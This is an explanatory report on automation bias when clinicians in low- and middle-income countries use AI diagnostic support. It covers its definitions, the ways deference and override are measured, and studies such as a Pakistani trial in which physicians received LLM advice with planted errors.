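# Automation bias in AI-supported clinical diagnosis in low- and middle-income countries

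## What automation bias is and who makes diagnoses where doctors are scarce

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, which leads to errors when the advice is wrong or missing. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits. In medicine, it concerns clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians on a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment. Much of this software now uses artificial intelligence (AI), including large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Developers and health services are bringing these tools to clinics in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), the countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold. In many of them, the person who reads the AI advice is not a doctor and has no doctor to ask. The tool can prevent or cause a misdiagnosis,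 depending on whether that person can tell good advice from bad.

### The main terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It lists medical diagnosis among the tasks where people still show this bias when they use AI.

A commission error is a mistake that comes from following wrong advice. For example, a child with pneumonia might come to a rural clinic with fever and fast breathing. If the AI suggests malaria and the health worker prescribes antimalarial drugs despite a negative malaria test, that is a commission error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. In the same clinic, the health worker might not count the child's breaths because the software, which normally flags danger signs, raised no flag.

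Clinicians made commission errors before LLMs existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The article also describes mistakes that LLMs could lead to, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a dangerous fungal disease.

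Complacency means paying less attention to a system that has usually worked. A clinician who stops comparing a system's advice with the patient in the room after a month of sound advice is complacent, even on days when the advice is right. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people are least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. Both occur in experts as well as novices, so neither is limited to health workers with short training.

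Some researchers dislike the word "complacency" because it blames the user. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) collect the objections. The tool's design may be at fault, or an overloaded operator may know that the tool is unreliable and still rely on it to save attention for other work. The second explanation is plausible in a crowded clinic, and if it is right, urging people to be more vigilant will not help much.

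The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct advice that would have helped. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to a preventable death. There are signs that under-reliance is common. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, discusses a randomized trial in which doctors worked through vignettes, the written patient cases that researchers use to test diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an LLM made by OpenAI, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Some of the gap may come from correct advice that the doctors rejected, and some from advice that they never managed to get from the model, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

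Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a health worker might accept an AI suggestion of pneumonia after counting the child's breaths, and reject a suggestion of malaria after a negative test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is any use of the advice. A clinician who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will get good results, but won't catch its occasional errors. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that the paper reviewed, 20 used novices, so the general literature is a weak guide to what clinicians do.

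The harm done by accepting every AI diagnosis depends on how accurate the clinician would be working alone. If an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the unaided clinician is right in 70, accepting every AI answer would add a net 20 correct diagnoses. Ten patients would still be misdiagnosed, possibly including some whom the clinician alone would have diagnosed correctly.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

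Airlines and regulators automated cockpits partly to reduce human error, and in the 1990s psychologists working with NASA, the US space agency, asked whether the new aids also caused errors. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in simulated flights and described the bias as a mental shortcut, in which people rely on a machine's prompt instead of searching carefully for information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students do monitoring tasks modelled on flying, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, they followed an average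 of 3.92. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. Too much faith in the aid does not explain their errors, since they estimated its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%.

Researchers looked for the same pattern early on in medicine, because radiologists already used computers to help read mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues found that such an aid reduced some readers' mistakes on some cases and increased other readers' mistakes on other cases, which average results had hidden. Like the students, readers who said they had little confidence in the tool could still show the bias and make worse decisions with it.

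### Three forms of AI support

The mammogram aid is software that reads medical images, the oldest of the three forms of support that researchers have studied in this field. Such software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray or a photograph of the eye, for example, or suggests a finding. The tool Alberdi and colleagues studied only marked places to look, and the human reader decided whether to call the woman back for tests. Readers can still take an unmarked image as reassurance. Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that readers may cut their own search short, or may want to see something more alarming than usual before they act without a mark, either of which would produce omission errors.

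A chatbot gives advice only when asked. A clinician with a puzzling case types in the findings and gets a written answer, often a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. The advice depends on the clinician's description, so it can't take into account a sign that the clinician missed at the bedside. Chatbots also sometimes make things up. *Black Box Warning* links this to automation bias, arguing that people who tend to defer to automated aids will easily overlook an invented statement.

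The newest form is an LLM that checks a clinician's notes automatically. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested one called AI Consult in Kenyan clinics. It works inside the electronic medical record and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the clinician's notes into guidance on diagnosis and treatment. The clinician does not have to ask a question and can accept, change or disregard the output. Such a tool can reach clinicians who do not suspect they are mistaken and would never have opened a chatbot. It could also lead to omission errors in any part of a consultation if clinicians come to read the lack of a warning as approval of the whole consultation.

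### Who makes the diagnosis

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Rural areas have fewer physicians per person than these averages suggest, because physicians tend to work in cities and in hospitals.

Other health workers therefore do much of the diagnosing. In Kenya they are often clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and see patients independently. In rural Nigerian clinics the main providers are often community health extension workers, who also hold a three-year diploma. Community health workers usually have far less formal training, sometimes only a few weeks. They visit households, treat a few common illnesses by following a protocol, and refer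 other patients to a clinic. An AI may suggest a diagnosis they have learned nothing about and can't check, whereas a physician can at least compare it with what they learned in medical school. Results from one of these groups may not hold for another, even within one country.

The shortage of staff is only part of the problem. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in LMICs occur among people who had already reached the health system. Something failed after these patients arrived, perhaps a missed diagnosis, but perhaps a drug out of stock or a referral that came too late. The estimate does not divide the deaths by cause, so we cannot use it to work out how many lives better diagnostic advice would save. It does show why developers aim AI at the consultation, where a second opinion is hard to get.

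### Why the setting could raise deference, or lower it

Researchers did most of the founding work on automation bias in simulated cockpits and in hospitals in rich countries. A clinical officer in Nairobi may rely on AI advice more or less than a radiologist in London does, and there are reasons to expect either.

Isolation is one reason to expect more deference to AI. Agweyu and colleagues note that primary care providers in these systems often face complex decisions without access to a senior colleague. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who gets wrong advice from an AI system that she believes to be more accurate than the average specialist. They suggest that overruling it may feel like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. Their argument is a legal one, based on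 a hypothetical case in a well-staffed hospital. Where there is no senior colleague, clinicians might give the AI system that authority instead. The clinics in the Kenyan trial are less isolated than some, though, because their operator, Penda Health, runs regular audits and peer review.

Time pressure adds to the risk. The median consultation in that trial lasted 11 minutes. Holm and colleagues list heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for attention.

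Checking an AI suggestion can also be difficult or impossible. A clinician who doubts a suggestion of tuberculosis can order a sputum test only if the clinic or a nearby laboratory offers one. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people doing a labelling task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Labelling is very different from medicine, but arranging a test for a patient who has travelled for hours surely takes more effort than correcting a label. Even in the Kenyan trial, which took place in and around the capital, only 166 of the 3,025 patients whom clinicians classed as at risk of diabetes had a test for it. Cost or habit may explain that as well as any lack of equipment.

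The AI systems' training data come largely from high-income health systems, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that the systems may fit poorly with the diseases, note-taking style and resources of an LMIC clinic. According to Sánchez, health systems in Latin America usually import such tools without evaluating them locally. This mismatch would not necessarily make clinicians defer to the AI more, but it could make deferring more dangerous, because a larger share of the advice would be wrong. Clinicians may also find the mismatch hard to notice. Challen and colleagues point out that an AI system can keep making confident predictions about patients unlike those it learned from, and a busy clinician may have no sign that the predictions have become less reliable.

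A visible mismatch, however, could have the opposite effect. Advice to order a scan that the district does not have, or to prescribe a drug that the pharmacy never stocks, quickly shows a clinician that the system does not account for local conditions. After a few such answers, the clinician may discount the rest, including the good ones. Bengio and colleagues note that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. A poor first week could therefore lead to lasting under-reliance.

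Clinicians could also defer less to a tool that disrupts their work. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited effect of older, rule-based tools in LMICs to rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinical routine. An LLM that reads ordinary notes removes much of the typing, but someone still has to read its output and decide what to do. With only 11 minutes for a visit, a clinician may therefore accept the advice without checking it, or close the window without reading it.

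These are all hypotheses that need to be tested with evidence from actual clinicians. If isolation and haste matter most, clinicians who receive wrong advice should do worse than those who receive none. If poor fit and friction matter most, even correct advice should leave most decisions unchanged. Both patterns could appear in one clinic if staff accept wrong advice about unfamiliar diseases but ignore sound advice about the fevers and coughs they treat every day.

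## How deference and override are measured

To test these hypotheses, researchers need to know which errors the AI advice caused. This is harder to measure than how often clinicians agreed with the advice, since a clinician and an AI system often agree because both are right, and sometimes because both have made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis set out eight possible outcomes for a case, since the clinician's own judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong. Most measures count only some of these outcomes, so researchers using different measures can get very different rates from the same data.

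### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a clinician sees 100 children with a cough and decides whether each one has pneumonia, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer. The clinician's first answer and the AI's answer are both right in 50 cases. Only the clinician is right in 10, only the AI is right in 30, and neither is right in 10. The clinician is therefore right in 60 cases before seeing the AI's answer, and the AI is right in 80. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree whenever only one of them is right, which happens in 40 cases.

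A harmful switch is a change from a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing AI advice. A beneficial switch is a change from a wrong judgement to a correct one. Suppose the clinician makes 4 harmful switches and 15 beneficial ones, and changes nothing where the two agreed. Accuracy rises from 60 to 71 (60 − 4 + 15). The two rates are:

- Harmful switch rate = harmful switches ÷ cases in which only the clinician was right at first = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%
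- Beneficial switch rate = beneficial switches ÷ cases in which only the AI was right = 15 ÷ 30 = 50%

The clinician makes 11 more correct diagnoses with the AI, but abandons a correct judgement in 4 of the 10 cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong. There is a net benefit despite this automation bias because the AI was right in three-quarters of the disagreements. In a clinic where the AI was less accurate, the same rates of switching could do harm. If only the clinician were right in 30 cases and only the AI in 10, those rates would produce 12 harmful switches and 5 beneficial ones, and correct diagnoses would fall from 80 to 73.

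The clinician in the original example would have scored 80 by accepting every answer, but with a harmful switch rate of 100%. The clinician actually lost 15 correct diagnoses through under-reliance and only 4 through harmful switches. Whether the clinician should defer more also depends on how dangerous each error is, which neither rate measures. A missed pneumonia can kill a child, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does much less harm.

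The rate of harmful switching depends heavily on the denominator. The same 4 harmful switches are 4% of all cases, 7% of the 60 cases that the clinician first got right, and 10% of the 40 disagreements. Raees and Papangelis divide by the number of disagreements in their formula for over-reliance. A rate based on all cases also falls when the AI becomes more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to catch, even if clinicians are no better at catching them.

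*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several common measures, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adds a ratio that combines two of them. Applied to the example, they give these results:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions | 79 ÷ 100 = 79% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 19 ÷ 40 = 47.5% |
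| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final decisions in those cases ÷ initial disagreements | 21 ÷ 40 = 52.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | Beneficial switches ÷ cases in which only the AI was right | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct judgements kept ÷ cases in which only the clinician was right | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | Beneficial switch rate ÷ harmful switch rate | 50% ÷ 40% = 1.25 |

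Relative AI reliance is another name for the beneficial switch rate, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus the harmful switch rate. An appropriate reliance ratio of 1 means the clinician switches as readily to wrong advice as to right advice. The ratio can look good for a clinician who rarely switches. A clinician who accepts 2% of the helpful corrections and 1% of the misleading ones has a ratio of 2 but gets almost no benefit from the tool.

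### Why the acceptance rate does not measure bias

The agreement fraction, or acceptance rate, is the easiest measure to collect because software can record it without anyone knowing the right answer. In the example, it is 79%. A clinician who never looked at the AI's answers would still have matched 60 of them, so most of the apparent acceptance involves no reliance on the AI.

Splitting the agreement rate by whether the AI's advice was right only partly separates deference from independent agreement. The clinician's final answer matched the AI's in 65 of the 80 cases where the AI was right (81%) and in 14 of the 20 where it was wrong (70%). In 10 of those 14 cases, the clinician had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

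In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists in China diagnosed 658 lung cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong advice in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI, so only 12 were changes from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

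Those 12 are 0.2% of all readings. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologists can have been right on their own in at most 39 of them, so they gave up a correct diagnosis in at least 31% of the readings where they were right and the AI was wrong. The AI did little damage mainly because it was seldom wrong, so the 0.2% figure alone overstates how well the pathologists caught its errors.

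A measure that pools right and wrong advice can also rise without any improvement in judgement, because when most advice is right, people who follow more of it make more correct decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

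The same explanation style can improve one switch rate and worsen the other. In the experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw example-based explanations were more likely to accept correct advice they had first disagreed with than participants who saw only which features the AI had used. They also gave up their own correct answers more often than participants who saw no explanation. Reporting only one of these rates would have missed either the benefit or the harm.

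*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. It compares their results with the best anyone could do by combining the human's own prediction with the AI's. In the 100 cases, a clinician who always knew whom to believe would score 90, but the cases may not contain enough information to make that possible, so the framework's benchmark is a fairer target than perfection. The framework requires a record of what the human thought before seeing the advice, which an ordinary consultation seldom produces.

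### Planted errors and the need for a group without AI

Researchers can do without a first judgement if they control the advice themselves. A planted error is a mistake that they deliberately put into AI advice to see whether clinicians catch it. They randomly assign some clinicians to clean advice and others to advice with planted errors, and compare the scores:

Accuracy gap = average score with clean advice − average score with flawed advice

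One strength of this design is that the researchers know where every error is. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group contains better clinicians, and participants do not have to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Committing first might make them defend their answer.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, a gap of about 60 percentage points. For very experienced readers, the gap was about 37 points.

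A gap of that kind contains two different things, the help that people get from good advice and the harm that they suffer from bad advice. Suppose doctors score 60% alone, 80% with clean advice and 60% with flawed advice. The gap is 20 points, but the flawed advice did no harm, because the doctors did as well as they would have done with none. If they scored 80% alone, the same gap would consist entirely of harm. Only a group without AI can separate the two:

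Accuracy gap = (clean advice − no AI) + (no AI − flawed advice)

*Trust or Verify?* (2025) is the registered plan for a trial of Pakistani doctors in which both groups receive AI advice, so no group works without it.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured clinicians' performance with and without AI. They gave 259 clinicians in the United States written cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. Each clinician worked through three cases alone and then six with AI predictions. For the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, seeing its predictions lowered treatment accuracy by about 12 percentage points, from 62% to 50%.

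Jabbour and colleagues also counted the two types of treatment error separately. When shown wrong AI predictions, clinicians treated more conditions that the patient did not have (55% against 40%) and left more real conditions untreated (41% against 31%). A single accuracy figure would not have distinguished these errors, which have quite different consequences in a health system short of drugs and hospital beds.

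Clinicians whose AI system withholds a prediction are a poor substitute for a group without AI. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians used a version that withheld its wrong predictions and told them it was deferring to their judgement. Their accuracy was 55%, and they left 42% of real conditions untreated, the same share as clinicians who saw wrong predictions. If the study had used these clinicians as the baseline, the harm from wrong advice would have seemed to be 5 percentage points instead of 12. The baseline it did use was cases without AI, which always came first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference.

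Planted errors may also be more frequent than a real system's errors, and easier or harder to spot. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions (30%) were wrong, whereas the AI that Guo and colleagues tested was wrong in about 2% of readings. People may become suspicious when they meet an error every few cases and complacent when they meet one a month.

### A before-and-after experiment in pathology

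Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI system with errors that occurred naturally. They showed 20 images of tumour tissue to 28 pathology experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists. For each image, the experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they run genetic tests on a tumour, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative.

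The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with the AI's estimates. In each round they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

To count switches, Rosbach and colleagues classed a percentage estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value, and wrong otherwise. The 25% threshold is the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, an expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold after starting on the other side. Of these switches, 38 were harmful and 29 beneficial.

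Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 of all 560 readings. That total includes readings in which a harmful switch was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate among the remaining readings must be higher. The 7% is close to the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, but such comparisons are reliable only between studies that use the same denominator.

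Although harmful switches outnumbered beneficial ones, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can hold because a switch is counted only when an estimate crosses the 25% cut-off. An expert who moves from 60% to 45% when the true value is 40% has improved a great deal without making a switch. Another who moves from 24% to 26% when the true value is 23% has made a harmful switch, but the estimate is only slightly less accurate. The AI would therefore be useful to a laboratory that only needed good estimates, but the harmful switches would be a concern if the laboratory used the cut-off to decide which tumours to sequence.

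The number of harmful switches was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 each. In those readings, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 points without it. With so few readings and such widely scattered errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information that one sees early on, such as a number on a screen. A harmful switch requires wrong advice and a changed verdict. Anchoring needs neither, because a number can pull an estimate towards it whether it is right or wrong, and without moving the estimate across any threshold. A common way to measure the pull is the weight of advice:

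Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 15%, sees an AI estimate of 35% and settles on 23%, the expert has moved 8 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the expert adopted it fully. If the true value is 15%, the AI has led this expert 8 points away from it, but the expert has not made a harmful switch because 23% is still below the threshold.

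The formula breaks down when the first estimate equals the advice, since the denominator is then zero. It can also give values below 0 or above 1, when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

Adjusted weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The average was 0.51. They checked it with a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. The expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Under the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

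The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but the bad advice still influenced them.

A weight of 0.44 may not be a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that people should give well-meant, independent advice a weight of about 0.5, but usually give it only about 0.3. A pathologist who averages two equally good estimates is being sensible. The weight of 0.30 that experts gave to poor advice is better evidence of a problem, although they did not know at the time which advice was poor.

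The experiment also lacks a group that read the images twice without AI. Experts who look at the same image two weeks apart will change some of their estimates even without AI, and some of those changes will cross the 25% threshold. The regression has the same problem, because if a second look brings experts closer to the truth and the AI is also fairly close to it, the AI's estimate will appear to have influenced them even if they ignored it. Guo and colleagues' data suggest that such drift is not trivial, since their pathologists went from right to wrong in 32 readings but adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis in only 12 of them.

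### Self-reported trust

Surveys that ask clinicians how much they trust or rely on an AI system are cheap to run and can reach clinics where no one could run an experiment, but the answers are only loosely related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less.

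Even if reported trust correlated perfectly with behavior, it would not show whether that trust was justified. The same high score could come from a clinician who is well informed about a very accurate system or from one at risk of accepting a poor system's errors. Skitka's experiment with students showed that low trust does not protect against such errors. Surveys are more useful for finding out why clinicians use or avoid a tool than for estimating how many errors it causes.

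### Expert review and the reference standard

In a working clinic, researchers can't ethically plant errors in advice about real patients, and clinicians rarely write down a diagnosis before the software responds. One alternative is to have experts read the records afterwards and judge whether each decision to follow or override the AI was justified:

- Justified following rate = justified decisions to follow ÷ all reviewed decisions to follow
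- Justified override rate = justified overrides ÷ all reviewed overrides

Researchers have used expert review in Kenyan clinics, and a Nigerian experiment compared different reviewers' verdicts. Expert review covers real patients and real AI mistakes, but on its own it can't show what the clinician would have done without the AI. An unjustified decision to follow the AI's advice may therefore be an error the clinician would have made anyway. The justified override rate also depends on which advice clinicians override. A clinician who rejects only absurd suggestions will have a high rate but may still accept many subtle mistakes.

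Any measure that separates right advice or decisions from wrong ones depends on a reference standard, which is whatever the researchers treat as the right answer. The same override can count as right under one standard and wrong under another. Suppose an AI system suggests malaria for a child with fever, and a clinical officer overrides it and treats the child for pneumonia. An expert panel reads the notes, finds no record of fast breathing and agrees with the AI. The supervising physician, who examined the child and counted the breaths, agrees with the clinical officer. A malaria test then comes back positive, which supports the AI's suggestion but does not prove that malaria caused the fever in places where many children carry the parasites without being ill.

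Expert panels draw on wider knowledge than one physician has, but they usually know the patient only from the file. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, describe this problem in studies where cancer specialists rate software-drawn outlines of tumours and organs. The reviewers often lack the physical examination, the endoscopy results and the other images that they would have in practice. If an AI system also worked only from the file, a panel may agree with it because both lack the same facts. That could make a clinician's sound override look like a mistake.

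Experts also disagree. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study of cervical cancer in which the software's outlines matched those of experienced specialists more closely than mid-career and early-career specialists' outlines did. A junior doctor who corrected the software might therefore fail a review by senior colleagues, even if another junior doctor would have approved the correction. Hiding which answer came from the AI removes one source of prejudice among reviewers but does not resolve these disagreements.

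The treating physician has seen the patient and may learn how the illness developed, but is often the person whose judgement the researchers want to test. If the physician saw the AI's advice before recording the final diagnosis, the advice may have influenced the reference standard. A switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one would then be missed, because the wrong diagnosis would count as the right one.

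Laboratory tests and later, more detailed examinations are less open to influence. Guo and colleagues studied quick diagnoses made from frozen tissue during surgery, and treated the later diagnosis from specially preserved tissue as correct. Many conditions in primary care have no such test. Where one exists, clinicians order it only for some patients, perhaps because they already suspect the disease or because the patient can pay. Accuracy among patients with a test result may therefore differ from accuracy among the rest.

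Small changes in the reference standard can matter because harmful switches are rare. In the 100-case example, suppose a better test shows that the AI, not the clinician, was right in 3 of the 10 cases where only the clinician had seemed right, including 2 of the 4 harmful switches. The harmful switch rate falls from 40% to 29% (2 of 7) and the gain in accuracy rises from 11 to 15 percentage points, even though the clinician's decisions are the same.

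Deference and override are harder to measure when the AI is an LLM. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that recent research on reliance has typically studied systems that predict a single label, such as whether a scan shows cancer. An LLM may give three possible diagnoses, two tests and a drug dose in one reply, and Raees and Papangelis point out that such output often has no fixed right answer. A clinician might accept the main diagnosis, ignore one of the tests and halve the dose. Researchers can score each part separately or grade the whole plan against a marking scheme, so the same consultation may count as deference under one method and as an override under the other.

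## Pakistani doctors given AI advice with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2026) planted errors in some of an LLM's replies and graded the diagnoses that physicians wrote after having the chance to read them. This avoided having to score every part of a reply. They registered the trial as *Trust or Verify?* and published it in *NEJM AI* as *Automation bias in large language model-assisted diagnostic reasoning*. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had none.

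### How the trial worked

The team, based at Lahore University of Management Sciences, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had an MBBS, the standard medical degree there, and full or provisional registration, so recent graduates could take part. They had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output.

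The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each group. All 44 had 75 minutes to diagnose the same six vignettes, either in person or by video link. That is 12.5 minutes per case, slightly longer than the median consultation in the Kenyan trial, and there was no patient to question or examine. The physicians could consult GPT-4o's recommendations for each case and conventional reference sources, but did not have to use either. One group received GPT-4o's recommendations unmodified. For the other group, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases and shuffled the order to avoid a recognizable pattern. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

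MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's entry in the US register ClinicalTrials.gov, describes the planted errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. This matters because if no doctor could have caught the errors, the trial would have tested medical knowledge instead of willingness to check.

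For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The scoring scheme in the ClinicalTrials.gov entry gives 18 points for the best top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative, and at most 1 point for each of the other items. If a physician lists one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the maximum is 30 points, 60% of which depend on the top diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?*, which the team registered before the trial, gave 2 points for the top diagnosis, or about 9% of the total on the same assumption.

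A change like that can affect the size of the result, especially if researchers make it after seeing the answers. There is no sign that they did so here, and the trial also reports the share of correct top diagnoses, which does not depend on how the other items are weighted. But this share and the overall score should not count as separate confirmations, because the top diagnosis carries 60% of the points and would account for about three-quarters of the gap in the overall score.

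### The results

| Outcome | Advice with planted errors | Advice without planted errors | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 73.3% | 84.9% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis | 76.1% | 90.5% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The adjusted gaps come from a statistical model. For the reasoning score, the journal version reports a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 18.9 points, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports the same estimate with a wider interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The difference hardly matters, since even 8.3 points is a sizeable loss. For the top diagnosis, the preprint's interval is 10.0 to 26.6 points.

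The team planned for 25 physicians in each group, expecting that to be enough to detect a gap of 8 points. It ended up with slightly fewer physicians and found a larger gap. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the trial was too small to estimate the difference precisely.

About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the planted errors apparently did not deter them from using it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues suggested in *Do as AI say* (2021) that showing AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. In the Pakistani trial, the advice was optional and the gap between the groups still appeared. The gap might have been larger if physicians had been required to read the advice, but the trial did not test this.

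### How large the effect was in the altered cases

The averages for the group with planted errors include three cases in which its advice was as good as the other group's. If the physicians did equally well on those three cases in both groups, the whole raw gap arose in the other three:

Gap in altered cases = 11.6 × 6 ÷ 3 = 23.2 points

The same calculation gives a gap of about 29 percentage points for the top diagnosis. If every physician finished all six cases, each group gave 132 top diagnoses, and the group with planted errors got about 19 fewer right. All 19 would have come from the 66 answers to altered cases.

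This also means that most of the wrong advice did not lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the altered cases were about as hard as the others, the physicians still chose the right top diagnosis in about 62% of them. Some must have read the wrong advice and rejected it, while others never opened it. Scores in this group also varied more from case to case (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7 in the other group), as one would expect if the errors spoiled only some of the answers.

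The errors could mislead only physicians who opened the advice. If 30% in each group never opened it, the gap in the altered cases among those who did was about 33 points (23.2 ÷ 0.7). For the top diagnosis, it was about 41 points. These figures are rougher than the others because physicians who used ChatGPT may have used it for only some cases.

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that the planted errors did not affect scores on the three unaltered cases. A physician who spotted an error might then have distrusted good advice. If that lowered scores on the unaltered cases by 5 points, the gap on the altered ones was 18 points instead of 23. The physician might also have started checking everything more carefully. If that raised scores on the unaltered cases by 5 points, the gap on the altered ones was 28 points. Separate scores for the altered and unaltered cases would make the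 assumption unnecessary.

### What the design cannot show

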